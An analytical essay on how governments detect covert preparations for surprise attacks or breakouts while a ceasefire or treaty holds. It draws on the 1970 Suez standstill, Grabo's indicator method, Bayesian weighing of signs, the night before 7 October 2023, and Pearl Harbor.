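# Detecting covert preparations for a surprise move while an agreement holds

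## What counts as a surprise move under an agreement

States that have signed a ceasefire, a non-aggression pact or an arms treaty sometimes go on secretly preparing an attack or a weapon that the other side thought the agreement had ruled out. Intelligence warning and arms control verification both aim to find such preparations in time, and the Suez Canal ceasefire of August 1970 was difficult for both. Egypt and Israel agreed to stop firing at 22:00 GMT on 7 August and, for 90 days, to leave the military position unchanged within 50 kilometres of the canal on either side. Egypt had been moving anti-aircraft missiles into its half of the zone for months, and almost certainly continued through the night of the deadline. Israel protested on 8 August, but the United States, which had proposed the ceasefire, could neither confirm nor deny the charge. According to the CIA's *The Arab-Israeli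 Ceasefire of 1970* (1973), an interagency review, neither Washington nor Israel had an exact picture of the zone when the ceasefire began, so neither could prove that a newly found missile site had not already been there. Between late July and mid-October the number of sites in the zone rose from 79 to 152.

A surprise move is an attack, or the unveiling of a forbidden capability, timed so that the other side cannot answer before it takes effect. The Suez missiles were the second kind because they restricted what Israeli aircraft could do near the canal, and many were in place before Washington had settled what it could prove. Covert preparation is activity that makes a surprise move possible and whose existence or purpose the preparing state hides. For example, an army corps camped near a border is plain to see, but the reason it is there may not be. Deception is deliberate action to make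 the observer draw a false conclusion. Building a dummy missile site that passes for a real one is deception, which goes further than hiding a missile in a hangar.

### Warning and verification

Tactical warning is notice that a move is starting or about to start, including its time, place or method. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* reserves the term for attacks whose forces are already moving or can no longer be recalled. Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons* gives the example of a line of radars detecting an attack that has begun. Strategic warning is an earlier judgement, made while preparations are still under way, that a rival intends or may intend a surprise move.

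Practitioners do not agree on what separates strategic from tactical warning. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found that some writers divide the two by timing, others by whether the message goes to a president or to a field commander, and others by how broad the danger is. He wants to retire both terms and sort warning by function instead, from scouting for unfamiliar threats to persuading the person who has to act. The old distinction is still useful under an agreement because the two kinds of warning allow different responses, though Proctor's scheme may suit an intelligence agency that monitors the whole world. A government with strategic warning can protest, ask for an inspection or quietly raise its readiness, while one with only tactical warning has to rely on the forces that are already alert.

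The words "or may intend" are there because the rival may not have decided yet. Proctor cites a 1992 US task force, which noted that analysts cannot easily foresee a decision that a foreign leader has not yet made. More than two years after Suez, the CIA review still called it debatable whether Egypt had always meant to break the standstill or had reacted to events. Analysts can also raise a false alarm by warning of a move that nobody is preparing. Warnings can fall between complete success and complete failure, and Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* for grading them along that range.

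Verification is the process by which parties to an agreement judge whether others are keeping it, using declarations, inspections and their own intelligence. UNIDIR's *Verification*, an entry by the UN's disarmament research institute, ties the term to compliance with treaty obligations. A United Nations working paper divides the process into monitoring, technical analysis and a final judgement, which it describes as political as well as technical. Both describe a process that the parties have agreed on, but in practice much of the evidence comes from national technical means, the satellites, sensors and signals collection that a state uses without the other side's help. Inspectors usually start from what the other party has declared, so intelligence agencies have to find an undeclared site, a facility that a party had to report and did not, before inspectors can examine it.

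A warning analyst tries to predict what the rival will do, while a verifier checks whether the rival is keeping the rules, so their standards of evidence differ. The US intelligence community's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961) held that warning would always be "a judgment of probability", since nearly every preparation that analysts could detect would also fit a wish to threaten, to deter or to be ready for defence. A breach has already happened, so the verifier may have direct evidence of it, such as a photograph.

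Knowing whether a state is violating an agreement does not settle whether it is about to attack, or the reverse. By early September 1970 the United States was satisfied that Egypt was violating the standstill, but in the same telegram to its missions it judged that Egypt could not mount and sustain an attack across the canal. Israel and the United States also differed over whether the violation was militarily significant, meaning large enough to change the military balance if nobody responded. Verification and warning do overlap. Grabo lists arms control verification among the newer warning problems, particularly where the other party may be trying to deceive, but she treats it as a speciality best left to its own experts.

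### Four kinds of case

Most past cases can be classified in two ways. The first is whether the move was an attack or a breakout. A breakout means going beyond an agreement's limits, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage before others respond. Breakout time is how long it takes to gain the decisive capability this way. The second is whether the agreement forbids or permits the preparation.

| | The agreement forbids the preparation | The agreement permits the preparation |
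|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | North Vietnam sends troops and arms south against the Paris accords of 1973, then launches its final offensive in 1975. | The Soviet Union and its allies hold exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, then invade on 20 August. |
| **Breakout** | Egypt builds and equips missile sites in the Suez standstill zone in 1970. | The Soviet Union readies a series of nuclear tests during the test moratorium and resumes testing in September 1961. |

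Verification can help in the left-hand column's cases, because the forbidden thing exists before the move and an observer who finds it has found a breach. In the right-hand column's cases, verification can work perfectly and still give no help, because an inspector who visits a lawful exercise will find nothing forbidden. The German-Soviet pact of 1939, for example, forbade the two states to attack each other but did not limit how many divisions either could station near the frontier, so Germany could mass an army there in 1941 without breaching the pact until it crossed.

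In such a case, an analyst can look for indicators, the observable steps that a rival would have to take, or would probably take, before a surprise move. Indicators are better evidence of readiness than of a decision to act. Davis writes that several weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the US warning staff judged that the Soviets were militarily prepared to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary. That was correct, but it didn't settle whether they would intervene. Others in the intelligence agencies argued strongly that fear of world opinion would hold Moscow back. Korea in 1950 is a similar case, although no agreement was in force there. North Korean army activity near the border had always turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres, but in June it was preparation for an invasion.

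Grabo offers a standard that does not depend on treaty text. If a state's build-up is massive, sudden and beyond any legitimate defensive need, there is a probability, even a high one, that the state means to use it. The standard is sound but limited, because someone has to decide what a legitimate defensive need is, and the state doing the building will have its own view.

The permitted breakout looks milder because it kills no one on the first day, but it can leave the other side behind for months. The nuclear test moratorium, for example, did not prohibit preparing to test. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States responded with underground tests within weeks but did not begin a new atmospheric series until the following April.

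The parties also dispute which column a move belongs in. Egypt never accepted that its missiles belonged on the left. The Press' *Egypt Denies Violation* (1970) reported that Egypt's military command claimed a right to move missiles within the zone and to replace them with others from outside, arguing that Israel would otherwise know where to aim. The terms did allow the "rotation and supply of forces". In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section* in Cairo, sent in late August, the State Department replied that rotation could not mean shifting a battery from one site to another, and asked why Egypt would want to move batteries unless it gained by doing so. The State Department's reading of the text is the better one, but getting it on the record took a fortnight and an exchange of diplomatic messages, and construction continued during that time.

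### Kinds of agreement

Some agreements give an observer more to check than others. An arms limitation treaty usually gives the most, because it names the weapons and sets numerical limits or bans, and it may also provide for declarations and inspections. A non-aggression pact forbids little besides the attack itself. Such a pact can even be a sign of war against a third party. The German-Soviet pact was signed about a week before the Second World War began, and Grabo recalls that observers almost universally read it as a signal that fighting was near.

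A ceasefire freezes forces in a particular place at a particular hour, which is hard to check because troops and mobile missiles can move overnight. Informal understandings have no signed treaty and often little exact wording. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with one, through an exchange of letters. Davis suggests that Soviet officials may have staged a charade in Hungary in 1956, withdrawing troops from Budapest as agreed and appearing willing to discuss leaving the country while a rapid build-up was under way. A voluntary pledge is looser still, because one party makes it on its own and can take it back. The test moratorium rested largely on parallel pledges of this sort.

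An attack during talks, with no agreement in place, is a related but weaker case. Japan was still negotiating with the United States when it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Negotiations can lull an opponent much as a pact can, but they give an observer no rule to hold the rival to and no right to inspect. The attacker violates only the expectation that neither side will attack during talks.

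### What an agreement changes for the observer

The most useful thing an agreement can supply is a baseline, the record of normal or declared activity against which an observer judges a change. A number in a treaty stays fixed, but without a baseline analysts have to form their own idea of what is normal, and that idea changes over time. Davis describes how a Soviet naval squadron in the Mediterranean was at first abnormal but became routine as it stayed and grew.

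How fresh the baseline must be depends on what the agreement limits. According to the CIA review, a lag of a few weeks might be tolerable for missile silos, which take a long time to build, but for troop deployments the timing could matter down to the hour. If the observer photographs the zone before the deadline, the other side can still lawfully make changes, but waiting until afterwards makes the first violations part of the baseline. At Suez, the American baseline came after the deadline. In a second telegram, drafted on 2 September, the State Department charged Egypt only with changes since 10 August, the first date for which Washington had reasonable evidence, and left out everything that Israel said had happened in the three days before that. The review's remedy was to have the inspection system running and collecting its own baseline before the agreement takes effect.

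Agreements can also give access. The Suez terms let each side fly reconnaissance aircraft without interference on its own side, up to 10 kilometres from the ceasefire line. This gives less access than an inspector has inside a factory, but it removes the risk that the other side will shoot at the aircraft. An agreement's rules can also turn an ambiguous act into a breach. *The Ceasefire/Standstill Proposal* (Rogers, 1970) barred both sides from introducing or constructing any new military installations in the zone, so a new Egyptian missile site would be a breach whatever Egypt intended. But observers can apply such a rule consistently only if they measure the zone the same way. Time magazine reported that the Americans measured it from the western bank of the canal, while the Israelis measured it from the middle of the shipping channel. That difference explained why the Americans had counted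 about ten more missile sites than the Israelis before the ceasefire.

All of these advantages require work before the agreement starts. Signing it also brings disadvantages, one of which is that people relax. No US agency estimated whether Egypt or Israel would abide by the standstill. Nobody asked for an estimate, and the CIA review adds that one might not have been welcome. Many of the analysts would probably have reasoned that if both sides bothered to sign, they intended to comply. Policymakers had assumed the same, so they demanded more proof when Israel said otherwise.

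An agreement also gives the rival permitted activities to use as cover. "Maintenance" was allowed at Suez, and Egypt described pouring concrete at missile sites as an addition to existing positions. Grabo notes that simple ruses of this kind, such as calling a deployment an exercise or offering talks on the eve of an attack, often work in the short term. An approaching agreement can also prompt a rush to make moves before it takes effect. The review attributes Egypt's hurry to move missiles forward partly to its expectation of a freeze, although this motive is inferred from the timing.

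A government may hesitate to accuse the other side of a violation because the accusation could destroy the agreement. In 1970 Washington believed that accusing Egypt would also end a whole peace initiative. Its public statement of 19 August allowed that some missiles had moved forward around the time of the deadline, but called the evidence that this had continued afterwards "not conclusive". Even in September, when the State Department was satisfied that violations had occurred, it preferred to press Cairo and Moscow in private. It first confirmed publicly that Israel's charges were correct only after that, as JTA's *Egypt's Violation of Standstill Accord Officially Acknowledged by State Department* reported. The American silence gave Egypt every reason to suppose that Washington had seen the early violations and was letting them pass. The same reluctance can extend to self-defence. According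 to Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, Stalin had abundant warning of the German attack in 1941 but held back from defensive measures because he thought that avoiding anything "provocative" might avert it.

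## Warning indicators and how they are weighed

When a rival's preparations break no rule, an observer has to judge them by what an attack would require. Cynthia Grabo specialised in strategic warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980 and wrote a classified handbook on how to make that judgement in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the public condensation of the handbook, describes a method that American agencies began to develop in about 1948. Analysts list in advance the steps an enemy would take before going to war, watch for them, and then weigh all their observations together.

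She credits analysts who worked this way with forecasting both the North Korean attack of June 1950 and the Chinese intervention that autumn, although hardly anyone believed them. She is judging her own profession, however, and a fair assessment would also have to count the forecasts of attacks that never came.

### Working back from the attack

Analysts draw up a list of warning indicators by working backwards from the attack to the preparations it would require. Before a war, a state has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. The state's military doctrine adds detail, because staff officers mostly do what their schools taught them. Its behaviour in its last real crisis adds more, because exercises almost never rehearse everything. American analysts refined their lists of Soviet indicators after the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which gave them some of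 their best evidence since 1945 of how the Soviet army mobilised.

Indicator lists are long, and "mobilisation" alone may break down into a dozen separate items. Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that analysts expect and "indication" for a report that somebody is actually taking it, though she concedes that many people use the two words loosely. She expects most items on the list never to be reported, because even a great national mobilisation involves a fairly small fraction of them and collectors will see a smaller fraction still. Steps that collectors will probably miss stay on the list in case they do detect one.

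The examples below come from her book. The division by lead time is only approximate.

| Type | Often weeks or months ahead | Often days or hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistics** | Supplies and support troops move forward; crews stockpile rails and bridging gear for repairs | Units draw their basic load of ammunition; transport aircraft gather near airborne troops |
| **Mobilisation** | The army calls up reservists, or keeps them beyond the peacetime limit | Routine training stops and units in the field return to base |
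| **Medical** | The state buys drugs in bulk abroad | Doctors receive sudden call-ups; blood collection rises sharply |
| **Civil defence** | Authorities move people out of a border zone | Air-raid precautions speed up after months of neglect |
| **Economic** | Planners shift resources from consumer goods to arms | Meat, fuel and railway wagons run short for civilians |
| **Political** | A more militant government takes office; propaganda at home calls for sacrifice | Leaders cancel trips; press comment on the dispute changes abruptly or stops |

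American indicator lists once had formal time phases, but the agencies dropped them because events repeatedly failed to fit them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations within a few days.

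Logistics takes up the most space on the indicator lists, and Grabo thinks it should. For analysts who expected the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the supply build-up was perhaps the most decisive evidence. Moscow could have moved divisions to the border merely to frighten Prague, but it also took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest, which made little sense unless the divisions were going to fight. Medical preparations interest her for a similar reason, since an army's medical needs may differ more between peace and war than any of its other logistical needs. Some analysts told her that their colleagues paid too little attention to these preparations.

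Political indicators are vaguer. Long meetings of a country's leaders may mean they are deciding on war or have trouble at home. A few weeks before the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the American commander in Germany, General Lucius Clay, cabled Washington that he sensed a new tenseness in every Soviet official he dealt with but had no data to support this. He was right, but an agency can't do much with a warning based only on a feeling.

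### Baseline, collection and judgement

Analysts need a baseline to judge which of these steps are unusual, and agencies easily overrate how well they know it. Grabo estimates that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time. An agency that reports every week that all is normal will therefore usually be right, even if it has collected nothing, and its readers will assume that it would notice a change. Training is hard to interpret because both an unusually high level of exercises and an abrupt halt to them appear on indicator lists. Heavy training may precede a war by months or years, while a halt tends to come when an army is going on real alert, so an agency may mistakenly report the halt as quiet.

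For collection, she relies most on a chronology that lists each item by the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. Steps that seemed unrelated may then turn out to have begun in the same week. Critics object that such a list makes coincidences look like a plan. She grants that this can happen, but answers that more of the information has nearly always proved relevant in hindsight than people thought at the time.

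Gaps in the chronology need as much care as the entries. An analyst may have no report of reservists joining their units because nobody called them up, which would be evidence against an attack, or merely because no collector was near a depot to see.

Analysts also disagree about how much proof they need before recording something as fact. In the summer of 1950, they received reports of troop trains running north through China, in some accounts day and night. The analysts who kept the official record of Chinese units would not move a unit on the map until they could identify it. Grabo estimates that this rule delayed warning of the build-up in Manchuria by at least six weeks. She prefers to treat what analysts can prove as the minimum of what is happening, which is sensible for warning because a late answer is useless.

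Finally, the analyst judges the evidence as a whole. Grabo wants analysts to compare each item with several explanations (preparation for war, peace, something in between, or nothing of significance) so that they don't drop an unwelcome one. Her book cites an experiment, published by Robert Folker in 2000, in which analysts familiar with this kind of structured comparison did better on two past cases. She then asks whether the rival's leadership is committed to the objective, whether force could achieve it, whether the rival has or is building the necessary strength, whether the political options have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable.

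She answers yes to all five questions for the Soviet Union in August 1968. The questions are less useful for Egypt before its attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli analysts answered no on military strength, and they were largely right that Egypt could not defeat Israel. But President Sadat had judged that even a failed attack would get him the political result he wanted. Analysts have to know what the rival would count as success before they can answer the question about strength.

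### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should report what the enemy can do, not what he intends to do. The rule makes good sense for a commander in the field. In November 1950, American-led forces in Korea came close to disaster because their commanders presumed that China did not intend an offensive and advanced towards the Chinese border without preparing for one.

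Grabo accepts that commanders should judge an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions, but she rejects this rule for governments, which expect their agencies to tell them what is going to happen. She also disputes the assumption that capabilities can be counted while intentions can only be guessed. The Chinese force in Manchuria in 1950 was probably at least twice as large as most American estimates, while in the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. In Vietnam, intentions were sometimes easier to judge than capabilities. For years there was little doubt that Hanoi meant to keep its units in the South supplied, but American analysts struggled to estimate how much was getting through.

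She treats capability as the main evidence of intention, because a large build-up is expensive and disruptive and there are cheaper ways to bluff. In the spring of 1944, for example, it would have been absurd for the German high command to conclude that nobody could tell what the Allied armies in Britain were for.

The argument is persuasive for cases of that size, but it has limits. A state may prepare in earnest and then get what it wants without fighting, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Grabo replies that the United States did intend to attack, depending on what Moscow did. That is fair, but it means a sound warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. The argument also assumes that preparations require substantial resources, so it applies much less to a force that is already stationed beside the border and needs only the order to go.

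Mixing judgements about capability and intention can be worse than making either alone. By March 1950 US Army intelligence was reporting, correctly, that North Korea could attack the South at any time, but added that it did not believe North Korea would do so for the time being. It never properly set out the grounds for this political opinion, which largely cancelled the military warning.

### How diagnostic an indicator is

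An indicator is diagnostic to the extent that it is more likely to appear when an attack is coming than when one isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of seeing the indicator before an attack by the chance of seeing it otherwise. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however alarming it looks.

Grabo mentions Bayes' theorem only in passing, as one of several systems that force analysts to look at every item, and she doesn't think they need the mathematics. But she tells them to ask how rare an indicator is in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war, and that frequency is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Some military steps have a very high ratio because armies seldom send prisoner-of-war interrogators to front-line units, lay mines in sea approaches or give commanders control of nuclear weapons unless they expect to fight. She therefore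 objects to the common remark that all indicators are ambiguous. A general hardening of foreign policy, by contrast, has a ratio not far above 1.

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining indicators, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

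odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that the rival is about to attack. Five indicators then appear, each three times as likely to appear before an attack as otherwise. If they are independent, meaning that, whether or not an attack is coming, seeing one doesn't change the likelihood of the others, the analyst multiplies the odds of an attack by 3 for each indicator. The odds rise by a factor of 243, from 1:49 to 243:49. The probability rises to about 6% after the first indicator, then 16%, 36%, 62% and finally 83%, so five fairly weak indicators have turned a remote possibility into the most likely explanation.

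Now suppose the rival also holds drills, and one drill would produce all five indicators together. Say the full set appears on 60% of the nights before an attack and on 20% of other nights, and that otherwise none of the five appears. Once the analyst has seen one indicator, the other four add no information, because they always appear with it. The ratio for the whole set is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so the odds rise only to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%.

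The same five reports can therefore justify something near a full alert or hardly any change, depending on how they are connected. An analyst who counts indicators and ignores the drill will overreact, reporting 83% when the right figure is 6%. An official who finds a separate innocent explanation for each report makes the opposite mistake, by assuming that five unrelated harmless things happened at once. On the figures above, if the indicators were independent, that would happen on about one ordinary night in 3,000. To dismiss all five reports, the official needs a single explanation that covers them all and is something the rival actually does.

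The most helpful indicator in such a case is one that the drill would not produce. If the analyst in the example also saw an indicator that was thirty times more likely before an attack than otherwise, whether or not there was a drill, the probability of an attack would rise from 6% to about 65%. Looking for that indicator helps the analyst more than collecting ten more reports that the drill would explain.

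The starting probability matters too. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 2%, five independent indicators raise the probability to only about 20%, and with a prior of zero they don't raise it at all. Frank Denny, who directed the US government's National Indications Center in the early 1960s, made the same point in a manuscript that Grabo quotes. He wrote that as long as the prevailing view is that an attack is inconceivable, nobody will accept any activity as preparation for one, and the evidence can't begin to accumulate. An agreement that seems to be working lowers the prior, often rightly, because most agreements don't end in a surprise attack, but that doesn't justify a prior of zero.

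No agency has real numbers to put into the formula for an event as rare as a surprise attack, and the 2% and the threes are guesses that would vary from one analyst to another. The exercise is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, above all about which reports have a common cause.

### Why the date is the weakest part of a forecast

Grabo argues in *Strategic Warning*, an article on the problem of timing, that neither the history of warfare nor the experience of warning analysts supports most people's expectation that the evidence will get clearer as an attack approaches. American planners long shared this expectation. A 1966 national estimate held that intelligence would probably give no warning of a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

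The movement of large forces and their supplies is the easiest step for observers to see, and it often begins weeks or months before an attack. Once it is complete, the attacker can strike more or less when it likes. The remaining steps are staff meetings, inspections, the issue of ammunition and the final order, which are easy to hide because they involve little visible activity. The last days may therefore bring fewer reports than the weeks before them, and even an apparent lull, which anyone waiting for clearer evidence will take as a sign that the danger is easing.

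In 1968 American intelligence judged that the Soviet forces around Czechoslovakia were in a high state of readiness by about 1 August. Concern eased when nothing happened in the first few days of the month, even though the supply build-up continued. The Soviet Union did not announce the end of its supply "exercise" until 10 August, and it invaded ten days later. Grabo points out that the military evidence gave no reason to relax, because the threat was still growing.

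Attackers also change their dates. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a set day, of which about 51% began on schedule, 44% began late and 5% began early. Bad weather and administrative problems caused most of the delays. So even a well-informed source who reports the planned day will be wrong nearly half the time. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, gave the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking in the west from 12 November 1939 onwards, and Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the true date, 10 May 1940, but by then the Dutch had received so many false alarms that they did not even alert their forces.

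Analysts can also mistake delay for a decision not to act. In October 1950, American analysts thought that the best moment for China to enter the Korean War was passing as North Korean resistance collapsed. In the week before the first contact with Chinese troops, the national warning committee judged it increasingly likely that China had decided against open intervention. The committee had assumed that China would act at the moment the committee itself would have chosen.

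Japanese intelligence did better in 1945 by forecasting when Soviet forces would be ready to attack instead of the date of the attack. Japan and the Soviet Union still had a neutrality pact, though Moscow had said in April that it would not renew it. Japanese officers watched Soviet forces gather in the Far East for about seven months and calculated that the build-up would occupy the Trans-Siberian Railway for at least 100 days. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and support troops, so the officers concluded that the combat forces were in place and could attack at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning of the hour. This method can give little more than an earliest date, but that is enough to decide when forces should be on alert.

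### The night of 6–7 October 2023

In 2023 Israel and Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, had informal understandings rather than a treaty. Hamas kept the border relatively calm, and Israel eased economic restrictions in return. On 7 October Hamas broke through the border and attacked communities and army positions in southern Israel.

Egypt may have warned Israel eleven days before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, though Israeli officials deny it. Ynet's *Egypt spy chief flew to Israel 11 days before Oct. 7* (2026) summarises a report in The Atlantic that Abbas Kamel, then head of Egyptian intelligence, flew to Israel on 26 September 2023 to say that Hamas appeared to be mobilising for a major attack. According to officials who learned of the visit afterwards, he gave no date or target, and urged Israel to make economic concessions. Flight records show an Egyptian aircraft on the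 ground near Tel Aviv for 67 minutes, but not who was present or what they said. In the days after the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office denied that he had received any warning from Egypt, directly or indirectly. Tzachi Hanegbi, the national security adviser at the time of the attack, denied in September 2026 that the visit took place.

If Kamel did deliver the message, it was weak evidence of an attack on any particular night, because Egypt would have pressed for concessions in any tense month, whether or not Hamas was planning an invasion. It should still have raised the prior probability of an attack. Ynet also reports an alleged warning from the president of the United Arab Emirates, which Netanyahu denies too. American and Arab officials said that the Emirati president was acting partly on assessments from Egyptian sources, so the two warnings, if both were real, were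 not independent.

The evidence of the night itself is firmer. According to Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, the Israeli army's investigation found that at least five signs reached Military Intelligence and the army's Southern Command:

- Dozens of SIM cards came on across Gaza.
- Hamas rocket units made unusual movements.
- Hamas changed the deployment of its anti-tank forces.
- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
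- There was movement near a bunker belonging to Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing.

In November 2026 the military censor also cleared for publication the change in the anti-tank deployment and the fact that Israeli intelligence had detected Deif entering a tunnel Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

Officials considered each sign separately and found an explanation that made it seem less serious. Eyal and Ben Kimon do not give the individual explanations, but an earlier account, JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm*, gives the one for the SIM cards. That account relies mostly on unnamed officials who contradict one another. The cards worked on Israeli networks, and Hamas wanted them so that its men could communicate inside Israel. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, was monitoring them for that reason. It had seen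 cards activated together more than once before, including at Passover in 2022. No one had tried to cross the border afterwards, and both the agency and the army had attributed the activations to drills. In October, officials first assumed that this was another drill.

The watch list worked in this case, because the agency knew which step to look for and saw it happen. The baseline was weak, because a few harmless activations are little evidence that the next one will be harmless. If there had been three, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating from very few cases, would give the fourth a one in five chance of turning out differently. That is too high for Gaza, because the formula assumes no prior knowledge and Israeli officials knew that drills were much more common than invasions. Even so, three harmless activations would not be enough to bring the figure close to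 zero.

Whether the other signs should have changed the assessment depends on whether they had also appeared during the earlier drills, which neither account reports. If Deif went underground and the anti-tank teams moved every time Hamas practised, the five signs counted as only one, and the calm reading was defensible. If he had stayed above ground at Passover in 2022, his move into the shelter was new evidence that a drill did not explain well. Fear of an Israeli strike might have explained it, but then officials would have had to ask why Hamas expected a strike that night. They could hardly have answered these questions by examining each sign separately.

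The list of warning signs does look stronger in hindsight. Investigators in 2026 knew which reports to pick out, while the officials on duty also had evidence pointing the other way. JNS's sources recalled that the army's spotters saw no suspicious movement beyond the fence and that the SIM cards were the only significant sign. The later findings contradict the second claim. The lack of movement was evidence against an attack only if the attackers would already have been in the spotters' view.

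Some senior officials took the SIM cards seriously. The head of the Security Agency went to its headquarters and stayed all night, and the head of Southern Command drove back from a family holiday in the north. Officials dispute how seriously Military Intelligence took the report. One army source said Military Intelligence dismissed the affair as an exercise, while a source inside Military Intelligence said its signals unit had tried to work out what was happening and had noticed suspicious signs. The chief of Military Intelligence was on holiday, nobody held the joint assessment he would have led, and nobody briefed the troops on the border.

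During the night some officials moved from the drill explanation to a second one, a raid by perhaps ten or twenty men at two or three points, which they expected in the morning at the earliest. The attack did come that morning, but by one army source's count, 3,000 men broke through at 30 points. Neither explanation involved an invasion on that scale, so officials could not count anything they saw that night as evidence for one.

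## Why preparations that were seen were not recognised

On the night of 6–7 October 2023, Israeli officials had the reports and explained them away. Governments have often made this mistake, and scholars disagree about why. Roberta Wohlstetter thought misleading reports hid the accurate ones. Richard Betts blamed limits of judgement and organisation that no reform can remove. An Israeli commission of inquiry blamed a fixed belief that led analysts to discount whatever contradicted it. Erik Dahl holds that most warnings are too general to act on, and that even a precise warning achieves little if the leader isn't ready to listen.

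These explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies. Better sorting of reports would help an agency that has too many of them. It would do little for an official who can already fit every report to what he believes, because he would explain away whatever the sorting brought to his attention.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. The classic study of the surprise is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. She uses "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy intention, and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. She concluded that Washington had plenty of signals but did not see them amid the far greater amount of noise (RAND, *Roberta Wohlstetter*, 2019). The signals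 are easy to pick out after an attack because by then everyone knows which reports mattered.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts the last ten days before Pearl Harbor, drawing partly on Wohlstetter's research. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November, but its intelligence officers in Hawaii expected any Japanese attack to fall on British Malaya. A few days later the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs. The carriers sailed in radio silence while stations ashore sent false traffic. Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, heard nothing from the carriers and assumed they were still in home waters, since carriers at sea normally had a different pattern of radio traffic.

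At 7:02 on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, an army radar on Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft. The duty officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, took them for American B-17 bombers and told the two privates at the set to disregard them. His mistake was plausible because some B-17s were due from the mainland that morning.

Noise does not fully explain the failure. The Navy withheld its war warning from the Army's intelligence section in Hawaii, along with the news that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes. The section was watching for sabotage, and Copple thinks this information would have shown it that sabotage was not Japan's most likely move. An air raid was not a new idea either. A year earlier, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, a senior commander in Hawaii, had written to the Navy's leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor, and American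 war games had opened with one. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article for CIA officers, attributes the failure instead to national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Wohlstetter allowed for some of this, because she thought that people notice the signals they already expect. Her theory is therefore less about the quantity of reports than the phrase "signals and noise" suggests.

Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, draws a different lesson from the same attack. Ikani quotes his complaint that scholars have "fundamentally misunderstood" why intelligence fails to prevent surprise attacks. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl argues that strategic warning is usually available but rarely sufficient. Leaders act when they have a precise tactical warning and are receptive to it, meaning they trust the source and take the threat seriously. He compares Pearl Harbor with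 the Battle of Midway six months later. By then, naval codebreakers in Hawaii could tell Admiral Chester Nimitz the target, the approximate date and much of the Japanese plan. Nimitz believed them and placed his carriers in ambush.

The Cuban missile crisis gives Dahl some support. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the weeks before each crisis to learn how governments might foresee such events, or at least make them less severe. In September 1962 American estimators judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. A month later a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites, and President Kennedy and his advisers were planning a response within a day or two of seeing the photographs.

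But receptivity is hard to measure separately from the outcome. A historian who knows that a leader ignored a warning will tend to call that leader unreceptive, which makes the explanation circular. Also, many of the successes Dahl cites are terrorist plots, in which the police can arrest the suspects on one good tip, an option no government has against an army across the border.

### Are failures inevitable?

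Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous. Analysts usually have too many reports and still lack the decisive one.
2. Judgement is therefore ambivalent. An honest analyst hedges, and a leader can pick whichever reading suits the existing policy.
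3. Reforms decay. An agency adds safeguards after a disaster and lets them lapse as quiet years go by.
4. Most remedies that would last have costs of their own, because they replace one kind of error with another or demand time that leaders don't have.
5. Leaders cause the major failures more often than analysts do. They often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and what they already think influences what analysts tell them.

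If this is right, a government can improve its analysts and still be surprised, because the error may be in a decision that analysts don't control.

Betts compares intelligence work to Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces (quoted in *In Print*, the Federation of American Scientists' 2007 notice of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*).

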